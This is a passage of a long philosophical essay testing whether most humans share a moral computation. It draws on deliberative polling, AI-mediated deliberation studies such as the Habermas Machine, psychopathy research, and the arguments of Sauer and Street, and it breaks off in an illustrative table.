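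Some opinions changed a lot during the event. The share of Republican participants who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving government bonds to newborn babies fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that the average Republican and the average Democrat ended up closer together on a majority of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most.

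The narrowing is real, and conformity is unlikely to explain all of it, because participants filled in their questionnaires confidentially and came from dozens of small groups. But the groups shared the same materials and experts, and a smaller gap between party averages does not show whether people within each party also moved closer together. About a year later, the researchers found that participants were more engaged in politics than the comparison group, which is evidence that the weekend had a lasting effect but not that their new opinions lasted. Many of the questions were also about which policies work, and someone who turns against a spending proposal after learning its cost may have kept the same values.

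Robert Luskin and colleagues, including Fishkin, studied whether discussion brought opinions closer together in 21 deliberative polls. Across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, they found only a faint tendency for members of a group to become more alike. They welcomed this result because critics of deliberation had warned that groups pressure their members to conform. But the result counts somewhat against the shared-computation thesis. If people share a moral computation and a weekend of balanced argument moves them towards its output, their answers should regularly converge, and mostly they did not. A defender can fairly reply that a weekend of discussion falls far short of idealised reflection, and that many of the issues were not mainly moral. As with slavery, though, this reply also makes agreement weaker evidence for the thesis.

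### Common ground drafted by a machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of a computer mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members ranked the best drafts and criticised the winner, the machine revised it, and they chose again. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

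*Habermolt* (2026) summarises the main result, that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), only a little over 56% of participants preferred the machine's version, and its statements included dissenters' views as well as the majority's.

People can endorse the same statement and still disagree about the question. If three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two do not, all five could endorse the sentence "Young people's interests deserve more attention in politics" without changing their minds. A machine that searches for the sentence most people will accept may find one that avoids the dispute. Tessler and colleagues' more useful finding is that members' own positions also moved closer, with agreement within groups rising by about eight percentage points on average. Participants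 wrote to the machine instead of arguing face to face, which should have reduced the pressure to conform. However, the same machine mediated every group, so any tendency to favour certain arguments could have pushed separate groups in the same direction.

Researchers who want evidence about shared values could instead ask the machine for a statement of where a group agrees and where it does not. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) counts such a statement as a form of common ground and suggests that it could serve as the agenda for the group's next discussion. Statements collected from many groups would show whether they get stuck on the same points. Pol.is, an older online system described in *Habermolt*, comes closer to providing this, because it groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and so maps their disagreements.

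*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's 2025 criticism that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that consensus should be the goal of deliberation. Agreement is also weaker evidence about the participants when the mediator is designed to produce it than when it appears without anyone aiming at it.

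Another limit identified in *Habermolt* is that participants must still find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its title refers to the remedy of delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That could save a great deal of time, but the representatives can agree before any human has reflected on the question. Their agreement would be at most a prediction of what people would accept, and researchers would have to check it by asking those people.

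### Which values are wiser?

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to measure where reflection leads people, as well as what their opinions are. They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how an AI system should respond to three requests chosen to be divisive, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant to get beyond slogans such as "pro-life" and find out what they thought was important to pay attention to in such a situation. It then summarised the answer as a value, such as helping the girl find out what she herself cares about most.

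Participants then read short stories about someone who had gone from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether this person had become wiser. When enough participants thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the resulting network a moral graph. Participants collectively considered the values where many arrows end to be the wisest. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out on top.

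The questions about wisdom come closer to idealisation than an ordinary opinion poll. A person can recognise a change as an improvement without having gone through it, as with Yudkowsky's short-distance extrapolations. If people with opposed politics draw the arrows in the same direction, that is some evidence that further reflection would move them the same way.

There are good reasons for caution, though. The participants judged somebody else's change in a story, and a language model had helped write both the stories and the values. A well-told story can make almost any change look like growth. The values are also more general than the verdicts people dispute. Two people can agree it is wise to help the girl reflect on what she cares about, even if one believes abortion is killing and the other believes it harms nobody. People can also think a procedure was fair and still reject its result,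 as people who lose elections often do.

### Estimating informed judgments from data

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg propose a more direct way to estimate what people would judge under better conditions. They start from a claim by the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would consider it unjust and unacceptable if they were better informed. Researchers can test such claims by giving information to some people and comparing their judgments with those of similar people who did not get it.

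The authors' example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their method has roughly these steps.

1. Ask the public and doctors which features of patients should and should not affect the decision.
2. Remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list.
3. Present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who does not. Participants choose a patient or flip a coin.
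4. Train a computer model on each participant's choices to predict what that person would choose in new cases.
5. Estimate how ignorance, confusion and bias affected the choices, and correct the model for them.

Researchers make the correction by running further experiments. To measure the effect of ignorance, they give participants one of four levels of information, from none to a lot. To measure confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether the number of features changes the weight a participant gives to each one. To reduce bias, they leave out facts such as race and check whether the model still treats similar patients differently. They could correct for order and wording by predicting what people would choose if they had seen both versions.

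In early surveys for the project, the great majority of participants thought that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, and nearly all thought that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. They disagreed about whether criminal records, mental health and the number of people who depend on the patient should count.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to help doctors, such as a surgeon who has to choose a patient at three in the morning, and they do not claim that idealised judgments are always correct. But because the method produces a separate model for each person, researchers could also use it to test the shared-computation thesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person's model subtracts 8 points from a patient for past heavy drinking and another's subtracts 2. If the corrected penalties are 5 and 4, the gap has shrunk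 from 6 points to 1. If they are 6 and 0, both people have become more lenient, but the gap is still 6 points. Researchers could make this comparison for thousands of pairs of people and dozens of features without the participants having to meet.

The result would depend on what the researchers count as an error. Most people regard racial preference in allocating kidneys as a bias, so the model leaves race out. If someone favours his own race but would regret it on reflection, this corrects his judgment by his own standards. But if he would still endorse the preference after reflection, it replaces his morality with the majority's and then counts him as agreeing with them. The researchers say they want to help people apply their own standards, not impose others, which would require them to leave the preference in the model of anyone who really holds it. The corrections also come from modest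 experiments, in which a participant may read a page or two about kidney disease. Using them to predict what a person would think after hearing every relevant argument assumes that more information would keep changing people's views in the same direction. The only way to check this is to give some participants much more information and see whether the earlier prediction was right.

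## Psychopathy and the argument from a common human brain design

Researchers have run too few experiments on informed judgment to show whether most people's verdicts would converge. Yudkowsky expects them to overlap mainly because of an argument from evolutionary biology. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argues that all humans must have nearly the same brain design, because sexual reproduction would break up any complicated alternative. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, whose work he recommends, had already made the argument in more detail, most fully in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990).

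### Why complex parts are nearly universal

A complex adaptation is a feature, such as an eye or an immune system, that evolved by natural selection and depends on many genes working together.

1. Complex adaptations evolve gene by gene, because a mutation that supplied all the parts at once would be fantastically improbable.
2. If gene B works only in the presence of gene A, B gives little advantage until A is common.
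3. Children get a random half of each parent's genes. Sexual reproduction therefore breaks up any set of genes that worked together in a parent, unless nearly everyone has the whole set.
4. So nearly everyone has the same complex machinery, and genetic differences between people mostly adjust it or damage it.

In Yudkowsky's example, an adaptation needs six genes, and 10% of the population has each one. Only one person in a million (0.1^6) would have all six. By the same arithmetic, each gene has to be very common for most people to have the full set. If an adaptation needs 100 genes and 99% of people have each one, only 37% will have all 100. If 99.9% have each one, about 90% will.

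One commenter objected that B can start to spread long before A is universal. Suppose B gives a 1% advantage to people who have A and does nothing for anyone else. If 20% of people have A, B still gives an average advantage of 0.2%. The objection is correct, but it affects only when B starts to spread. Both genes should still become nearly universal as long as they remain useful.

The argument allows one large exception, which is sex. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, but they share almost all their genes. Men carry the genes for building a uterus, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which of two developmental programs runs.

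Tooby and Cosmides expect other genetic differences to be mostly matters of degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but they all have the same basic design. Similarly, everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, though some people become aggressive more easily. Tooby and Cosmides compare genetic variation to 10,000 microscopic lesions scattered at random through each brain, plus a few larger ones.

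They attribute much of this variation to parasites. People can have the same organs made of slightly different proteins, which makes it harder for a parasite adapted to one person to infect the next. Similarly, a wooden house and a brick house can have the same floor plan and be alike for the people who live in them, but termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the brick one.

### From a common design to common values

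This argument makes it very unlikely that some humans have an elaborate moral faculty that others lack the genes for. It gives much less reason to think that people with the same faculty will value the same things. Yudkowsky says that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. If so, people with nearly the same design can differ so much that one discovers general relativity and another can't follow it, and they may differ as much in their values.

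In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky denied asserting that all humans end up in the same moral frame of reference. He said only that people usually underestimate the psychological unity of humans. If humans did fall into groups with different moral frames, he would expect the groups to be something like children, men, women and people with particular kinds of neurological damage, rather than Muslims and Christians.

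Small variations can change a verdict, as the differences in reluctance to interfere do in the invented trolley scores. A gene that affected only how much someone cares about strangers would count as a simple variation, but it could determine whether he helps them.

Selection on simple variations can also transform social behaviour quickly. In an experiment begun in Siberia in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues bred only from the tamest foxes in each generation. Within a few decades they had foxes that sought out human company, although new complex machinery had not had time to evolve.

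Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argued in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009) that human populations have also changed since the invention of farming. Their best evidence is about physical traits, such as the spread of the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Their suggestion that early states made people more submissive by killing rebels is speculative, since nobody has identified genes that changed for this reason. Tooby and Cosmides had already accepted that the best threshold for anger may vary a little from place to place. But they reported that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, which suggests that inherited temperament varies more among neighbours than between nations.

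Natural selection can even preserve different types indefinitely, if each type does better when it is rare. In a standard model, hawks fight over a resource and doves back down. Suppose the resource is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 10. A hawk gains 2 from meeting a dove and loses 4 on average from meeting another hawk. Two doves get 1 each, and a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. If p is the share of hawks, the two types do equally well when

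−4p + 2(1 − p) = 1 − p

which gives p = 0.2. If more than 20% are hawks, doves do better and become more common, and if fewer are, hawks do. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that some psychopaths are the product of this kind of selection, as cheats who prosper because most other people cooperate.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that such strategies can coexist. But they argue that a complicated strategy can't depend on dozens of genes that only some people have, because sexual reproduction would split those genes up. They conclude that everyone must carry the genetic instructions for every strategy, and that a single gene or a cue from the environment selects which one a person uses. They expect cues to do this more often than genes, because whether aggression is useful depends on whether the people nearby exploit the peaceful or punish aggression.

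This answer preserves the claim that humans share a brain design, but it weakens the inference that they share a morality. If one set of genes can contain programs for both male and female bodies, it could also contain programs for both cooperators and cheats.

Experience could make people's values differ without any genetic differences. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object someone gives it. Two identical machines would have different goals if one got a paperclip and the other a pencil. Humans are much less malleable, but the commenter suspected that experience also sets some of their values, perhaps permanently. His example was whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace, a question that people from different cultures answer differently. Another commenter expected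 such differences to disappear once people learned about the other cultures they could have grown up in. That seems more likely for customs people have never questioned than for values they use to judge other cultures.

The evolutionary argument therefore supports a common structure, such as Mikhail's moral grammar, much better than it supports common settings. People who seem to lack concern for others are the hardest test of how much those settings can vary.

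### What psychopaths judge to be wrong

Psychopaths show little remorse or concern for others, and are often impulsive and manipulative. Researchers usually identify them with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. A trained assessor scores each of its 20 items from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 or more conventionally counts as psychopathy in North America. European researchers often use a lower threshold.

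Many studies use a task that small children can do. By about the age of four, most children say that hitting somebody would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only if there is a rule against it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave stories about such acts to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The other patients drew this distinction, but the psychopaths tended to say that talking in class, too, would be wrong even if the rules allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as wrong only because it broke a rule. He suggested that they were trying to show that they had reformed. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did when they explained why an act was wrong.

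In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl ran a study that removed the incentive to call every act wrong. They showed 109 prisoners a list of acts, some of which other people had judged wrong regardless of the rules. They told the prisoners how many such acts there were and asked them to identify those acts. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but their intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

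This version of the task is harder to fake, but people can more easily pass it without making a moral judgment. An atheist who knows the Bible well can pick out the acts that Christians call sins without believing in sin. Similarly, a prisoner could know which acts other people condemn without condemning them himself.

In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record for their own verdicts on moral dilemmas, including trolley problems. All three groups judged harm less permissible when it was up close and personal, as in Footbridge. This is evidence against the theory that an emotional reaction to pushing someone explains the usual verdict, since psychopaths should react less. But a study this small would detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the ratings of psychopaths and people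 with no record only about a third of the time. In 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that, among prisoners, psychopaths with low anxiety approved of personal harms more often than non-psychopaths did.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (in print 2018). They found that psychopathy is associated with unusual moral judgments, but only weakly. A weak correlation of 0.2, for example, would leave 96% of the variation in people's judgments unexplained by psychopathy.

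Later research has not settled the matter. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* calls the evidence on whether psychopaths can judge correctly "quite mixed". It describes a study in which Samantha Fede and colleagues scanned the brains of about 250 male prisoners while the men made moral judgments. Fede's team reported that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were more likely to call acts such as stealing "not wrong". The sample is one of the larger ones, and the finding counts against the view that psychopaths' moral judgments are entirely normal.

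Some of psychopaths' unusual moral verdicts may come from not recognising what a victim feels. In 2012 Abigail Marsh and Elise Cardinale found that people with strong psychopathic traits were worse at identifying which remarks would frighten someone, and considered it more acceptable to make such remarks. If they misjudge only how frightened the victim will be, they have made a factual mistake that idealisation would correct. But if they know how frightened the victim will be and still think the remark acceptable, they weigh fear differently from other people.

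### Judging an act wrong and caring that it is

Cima and colleagues called their article "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care". Their dilemmas tested only whether psychopaths know right from wrong. The researchers inferred that psychopaths don't care from the offenders' diagnosis and crimes.

Other studies come closer to measuring concern. *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions* (Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, 2018) reports on 121 students and 205 other adults. People with higher psychopathy scores were less concerned about preventing harm and promoting fairness, but no worse at telling moral decisions from immoral ones. Few participants would have been psychopaths by Hare's standard, so the result mostly describes variation within the normal range.

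What people say they would do also differs from what they say is permissible. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding*, Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to perform the action in each of 48 dilemmas, and people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm others. In 2013, Sébastien Tassy and colleagues had asked about both willingness and acceptability, and found that people with strong psychopathic traits were more willing than others to sacrifice someone but did not judge the sacrifice more acceptable.

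How this affects the shared-computation thesis depends on what counts as a moral verdict. If sincerely calling an act wrong is enough, most psychopaths may hardly be exceptions to the thesis. But on Yudkowsky's account, "should" labels whatever a person's own planning aims at when it works properly. If a psychopath's planning gives no weight to other people, he may be using "wrong" to report the output of everyone else's computation. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is completely unmoved by an act's wrongness can sincerely judge it wrong, and data on how prisoners label acts can't settle the question.

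### The pill test

*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* proposes that a psychopath still shares our moral frame if, fully informed, he would take a pill that ended his psychopathy. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill if he learned that his ability to care about others was neurologically damaged, but he allows that some psychopaths might refuse.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about other people. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he values humanity and doesn't want to be alone in some unoccupied region of the space of possible minds. That is a good reason for someone with weak concern for others to want more of it, but not for someone with no concern at all, whose membership of the moral community is most in doubt.

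The test also assumes that a psychopath could be fully informed and still be a psychopath. If he has never felt concern for a stranger, he arguably doesn't know what he would gain from the pill. Letting him feel that concern would inform him, but it would also partly change him as the pill would, before he had chosen to take it.

The test would have to consider a prisoner's reasons as well as his choice. He might take the pill to get parole or because he is lonely, and neither reason would show that he shares anyone's morality. Another might agree that he would be a better person afterwards but refuse because he dreads the guilt.

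The test is also in tension with Yudkowsky's reason for refusing his other pill, the one that would make murder seem right. He would refuse it because it would make him pursue something other than what he now means by "right". A psychopath whose computation gives no weight to other people could refuse the cure for the same reason. He would accept it on moral grounds only if his present values already gave him some reason to care about others, so the test measures whether they do.

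Nobody can run the test, because there is no such pill and no way to inform anyone fully. Researchers could ask psychopaths what they would choose, but those in prison have obvious reasons to say they want to be cured. Treatment that reduced reoffending would not show what they would choose either, since a man can stop committing crimes because he is tired of prison.

Several commenters thought that many ordinary people would take the reverse pill and become psychopaths, at least if it had few social consequences. One asked Yudkowsky whether he would take a pill to care less if he learned that his ability to care about others was overactive compared with most people's. If staying close to the rest of humanity is a good reason to take the first pill, it is also a reason to take this one. Someone who would take only the pill that makes him care more is relying on the value of caring, which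 the psychopath doesn't accept.

Another commenter refused the reverse pill because it would lead him to do things he now finds obnoxious. This is a sensible reason, but a contented psychopath could give it too. If everyone prefers the level of concern he already has, the test shows only that people like to stay as they are. A more informative test would offer psychopaths and ordinary people the whole range and ask how much concern each person would choose to have if fully informed. If the two groups chose similar levels, that would be strong evidence of a common standard. If many ordinary people chose to care much less, their choices would be a bigger problem for the thesis than psychopaths are.

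### How many exceptions "most humans" allows

Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 4.5% of adults in the general population are psychopaths, based on all the usual measures combined, but only 1.2% by Hare's checklist. The data come from a limited number of countries. If the lower figure held everywhere, about 70 million adults would be psychopaths.

The existence of psychopaths is compatible with the claim that most humans share a moral computation. Even if every psychopath had a completely different one, more than 95% of people could still share the same one. If 4.5% of people are exceptions, the chance that two people picked at random both have the shared computation is 0.955^2, or about 91%.

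This second figure matters because Yudkowsky recommends presuming that the person you are arguing with is asking the same question as you. If only 51% of people shared a procedure, the thesis would be true of most humans, but two strangers would both have that procedure only 26% of the time. At least 71% of people must share the procedure for the presumption to be right more often than not, since 0.71^2 is just over a half, and about 95% must share it for the presumption to be right nine times in ten.

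Classifying dissenters as defective to reach those figures would be cheating. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* complained that Yudkowsky's treatment of psychopaths came close to this. Excluding psychopaths is partly circular, because Hare's checklist counts lack of remorse and callousness among the symptoms. Researchers would need to identify exceptions by criteria other than those people's moral views, such as a specific brain injury, or else count them as evidence against the thesis.

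Psychopathic traits also seem to vary continuously across the population. Among people who would never meet the criteria for psychopathy, many care little about strangers and some care a great deal. Yudkowsky mentioned in the same discussion that Michael Vassar, an associate of his, had tried to persuade him to worry more that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish. If these ordinary differences survived reflection, they could cause far more disagreement than psychopaths do, because they affect nearly everyone.

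## Whether agreement points to a shared target or only to a shared origin

If natural selection gave nearly everyone similar moral machinery, people may agree only because of that common origin. Two clocks from the same factory can both run ten minutes fast, in which case their agreement is no evidence about the time. The shared-computation thesis is stronger than the claim of a common origin, because it also requires that people who argue about right and wrong are mostly looking for the same answers and would find them if they reasoned well enough.

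### Sauer's argument from agreement

Philosophers have usually treated moral disagreement as evidence against moral facts. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) instead argues from agreement. He claims that if there were mind-independent moral facts, we would expect a lot of moral disagreement, and that since we do not find much, moral realism is false.

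Sauer defends the claim that objective facts would lead to disagreement, even though people who look at the same thing usually agree about it. He compares morality with science, where discovering objective truths often takes long, methodical work by professionals, and the results can be so counterintuitive that untrained people don't believe them. His examples include inertia, natural selection and the economics of trade. If moral facts were like that, it would be surprising if untrained people in very different societies had all found the same ones.

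*The Argument from Agreement* (2020), a blog post with the same title as Sauer's paper, makes the familiar objection that realism by itself predicts neither agreement nor disagreement. The post also denies that most scientific truths are counterintuitive. Nobody is surprised that a mug doesn't fall through a desk, and a physicist reading a dial relies on everyday beliefs about light and solid objects.

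This is a good objection, because a realist can say that some moral facts are easier to find than others. People would then agree that pain is bad and argue about whether to push a man off a bridge, just as they agree about mugs and argue about quantum mechanics. Sauer could answer that people can see and touch mugs, while robust realists have not identified any such way of detecting wrongness. But that is a different complaint about realism, and it would apply however much people agreed.

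Sauer's comparison with physics is more useful for showing that people can agree because they share a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues reported that many people expect a ball dropped by someone walking to fall straight down, when in fact it keeps moving forwards as it falls. These people's agreement is very poor evidence about how balls fall, though it is evidence about how human minds represent motion.

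Sauer's other premise, that we do not find much moral disagreement, is much more plausible for broad values than for detailed rules. It also seems to be false of professional philosophers. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, notes that philosophers have studied morality carefully for centuries and still disagree about its basic principles. If objective facts lead us to expect disagreement, as Sauer says, their disagreement should count as evidence for realism. But Brian Leiter, following Nietzsche, uses it as evidence against realism. Singh concludes that it isn't evidence for either side.

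That conclusion doesn't follow, because two detectives can draw opposite conclusions from a fingerprint that still has value as evidence. One of them may have misjudged how likely the fingerprint was under each theory of the crime. Singh's better argument against Leiter is that philosophers also disagree about whether moral realism is true. If long disagreement among experts showed that a question had no objective answer, the question of moral realism would have none either, and Leiter could not claim that realism is objectively false.

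Mikhail compares morality with grammar, which may be a better model for it than physics. English speakers with no training agree about simple sentences, while linguists still argue about the rules behind them. The speakers' agreement is unsurprising because facts about English grammar depend on what is in their heads. If "right" names the output of a procedure in people's heads, we should likewise expect people to agree easily about simple moral cases and argue at length about moral theories.

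Sauer's evidence therefore fits a target that depends on human minds somewhat better than one that doesn't. It doesn't show that there is a single target, because people who shared only a few dispositions would also agree about simple cases. It also doesn't rule out realism altogether. Enoch's *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* defines realism as the claim that some moral truths are perfectly objective, which allows that others are not. Such a realist could accept that loyalty to kin depends on human nature and still hold that the wrongness of cruelty does not.

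### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Unlike Sauer, who relies on the extent of moral agreement, Street (2006) relies on its content in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She lists judgements that are common across times and cultures, such as that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who has treated us well deserves good treatment in return. She then considers reversed judgements that people could have held, such as that kindness deserves injury, or that the danger of an act is a reason to do it. Creatures with such values would have left few descendants, which explains why we don't meet any.

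Street thinks natural selection shaped unreflective feelings that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to return favours". A bird may feel such a pull to feed its chicks, and chimpanzees seem to feel one towards others who have groomed them or shared food. These feelings later influenced the judgements that humans put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called on to kill infants fathered by other males, and the mothers would not resent it. Our considered moral views would probably be very different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and her conclusion depends on the outline being right.

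Street's target is the robust realist, who she argues cannot explain how independent moral truths relate to the influence of natural selection.

If natural selection's influence on our values is unrelated to moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck, as a boat left to wind and tide could reach Bermuda only by luck. The realist may reply that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street answers that people can test a value judgement only against the facts and their other value judgements. If natural selection has made most of those judgements unreliable, people who reflect are mostly using unreliable judgements to correct other unreliable judgements.

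If natural selection and moral truth are related, the most attractive proposal is that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured giraffes for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, judging that a favour deserves a favour helped our ancestors because it made them return favours, which kept their partners helping them. The judgement worked like the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot surface, and it would have worked just as well if it were false.

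The adaptive link account needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't require independent moral truths. It also explains why natural selection favoured these judgements over others. On the tracking account, these judgements are true, but the account still needs an explanation of why recognising such truths would have helped anyone raise children.

Some realists defend the tracking account anyway. Artiga (*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, 2015) argues that the three main objections to it are flawed, so realists can resist Street's dilemma. Tracking seems most believable if moral facts concern something that affected survival, such as whether an act promotes cooperation, and much less believable if they are a special kind of fact that never caused anything.

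David Enoch has elsewhere defended a reply that does not require natural selection to have favored our values because they were correct. Natural selection made us value things that promote survival, so if survival is at least somewhat good, many of our values would be correct. The goodness of survival would be a third fact that connects our values to the moral truth.

This reply is weak because natural selection would have made us believe survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch can fairly say that nobody can defend any human faculty without relying on it. For example, we check our eyesight by looking at things. But Street also imagines people who evolved like social insects and cared about their own lives only as far as they served the colony. They could start from the premise that serving the colony is good and conclude, by the same reasoning, that evolution had made their values correct.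 Enoch's reply shows how our values could be both evolved and true, but it gives little reason to think ours are true rather than theirs.

### What evolution does to a shared computation

Street's dilemma is aimed at moral realism, and it does not apply to extrapolated volition. Street classes as antirealist any view on which a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge after reflection, even though Arbital calls its own view a form of realism. On Yudkowsky's account, there was no separate moral target for natural selection to push humans away from, because natural selection built the function that the word "right" refers to. Explaining how people came to use a word does not show that they are mistaken about what it means. For example, the Norman Conquest is part of the reason English speakers say "beef", but this does not suggest that they misunderstand the word.

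A critic may still ask whether killing infants would have been right if we had evolved like lions. Yudkowsky can say no, for the same reason that taking a pill that made us want to murder wouldn't make murder right. But the lion-like people could say the same about us, and no neutral standard would favour either side. A robust realist will see this as a reason to reject his account. The objection doesn't affect the claim that humans mostly share a function, since all humans have the same ancestors.

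An evolutionary explanation does compete with that claim, since a few inherited dispositions could produce the judgements on Street's list. People who learn where their values came from may also change them. A man who learns that he distrusts foreigners partly because distrust helped his ancestors survive raids may decide that this is a bad reason and try to get rid of the feeling. His brother may keep his own distrust, reasoning that his love for his children evolved too and he wouldn't give that up. Yudkowsky's idealisation includes self-knowledge, so both brothers would learn these facts about themselves. Their values could then differ more than before, because they disagree about which origins discredit a value.

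### Bob and Sally

People who are looking for the same answer must be asking the same question. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* takes an example from Richard Chappell in which Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. Chappell objected that, on Yudkowsky's account, Bob's claim is true if Bob's own morality forbids abortion. Sally could admit that Bob's morality forbids it, so it is unclear what she is denying.

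Yudkowsky answers that two people disagree when they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them is wrong about it. He imagines Bob and Sally describing their argument about abortion with unrealistic sophistication. Bob thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong, while Sally thinks most would come to agree with her if they knew the facts and arguments she knows. Each therefore expects the other's procedure to support his or her own answer. Bob adds that the two procedures don't have to be identical, as long as they are similar enough to give similar answers on abortion. If they are, at least one of Bob and Sally is mistaken about abortion, and if they are not, both are mistaken in thinking they disagree.

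Ordinary conversations sometimes go wrong in this way. Two people on the telephone may argue about whether the bank closes at five when one means the branch in York and the other means the branch in Leeds. They could both be right, and they will stop arguing when they notice they mean different branches.

Chappell replied that he had meant to describe a harder case, in which Bob's morality really does forbid abortion and nobody disputes this. He thought that Bob and Sally could still disagree, even if no rational argument could move one or both of them, and he saw the denial of this as a significant weakness of Yudkowsky's theory. He liked the account of everyday arguments, but he thought that Bob and Sally's hope of persuading each other reflects the concept of morality itself, which he took to involve standards common to all fully reasonable agents.

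The best evidence for Chappell's view is that Bob would probably go on thinking Sally was wrong even if a brain scan showed that their functions gave different answers on abortion. The people arguing about the bank, by contrast, would drop the subject. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a similar case, called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" as we do, to guide action and to praise one another, but their use follows a different ethical theory. Horgan and Timmons thought it natural to say that we disagree with these people about what is right, and odd to say that their word has a different meaning.

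Yudkowsky's best case starts from the point that people's sense of disagreeing needs explaining and may mislead them. He accepts that moral disagreement exists but denies that Chappell can treat it as an unquestionable premise. Even if Bob and Sally have different functions, they still want incompatible laws, and only one can pass. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. It would explain why they keep arguing after the scan, without assuming a fact about abortion that no argument could ever reveal to one of them.

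Chappell seems to be right about what most people think they are doing when they argue, because Bob doesn't think he is merely trying to get his way. Yudkowsky explains more clearly what could make Bob or Sally correct. What agreement is evidence for also depends on which view is right. On Chappell's view, people with very different psychologies can aim at one standard, so how much they agree doesn't settle whether they share a target, whereas on Yudkowsky's view they share a target only to the extent that their procedures match.

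Even if two people's procedures match on most moral questions, they may not match on the questions those people argue about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's and Sally's idealised verdicts match on 950 of 1,000 moral questions. They currently disagree about 20 of those 950, because one of them has made a mistake, and about 40 of the 50 on which their idealised verdicts differ. They will then argue about 60 questions, and 40 of these have no answer that both procedures would return.

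If mistakes were more common, and they currently disagreed about 190 of the 950 questions that have a shared answer, only 40 of their 230 disputes, or about 17%, would lack one. Yudkowsky's advice to presume that other people are asking the same question is therefore sound only if moral mistakes are common and people's procedures are similar.

### The same arguments in a different order

If, as Street says, people can test their values only against other values they hold, then the values they reach depend on the ones they start with. People whose values are close now will stay close only if reflection doesn't magnify small differences. Whether it does can depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, just as philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases depended on which case came first.

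Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the weight they give to the interests of farm animals on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as human interests). Ana starts at 52 and Ben at 48. They hear two arguments. The pain argument is that pain matters equally whoever feels it, which supports a weight of 100. The contract argument is that only beings who can make agreements have moral claims, which supports a weight of 0. Ana and Ben respond to arguments by the same rule. They move halfway towards any conclusion within 60 points of their present view and dismiss any conclusion further away as absurd.

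| Person | Order of arguments | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pain, contract | 52 | 76 | 76 |
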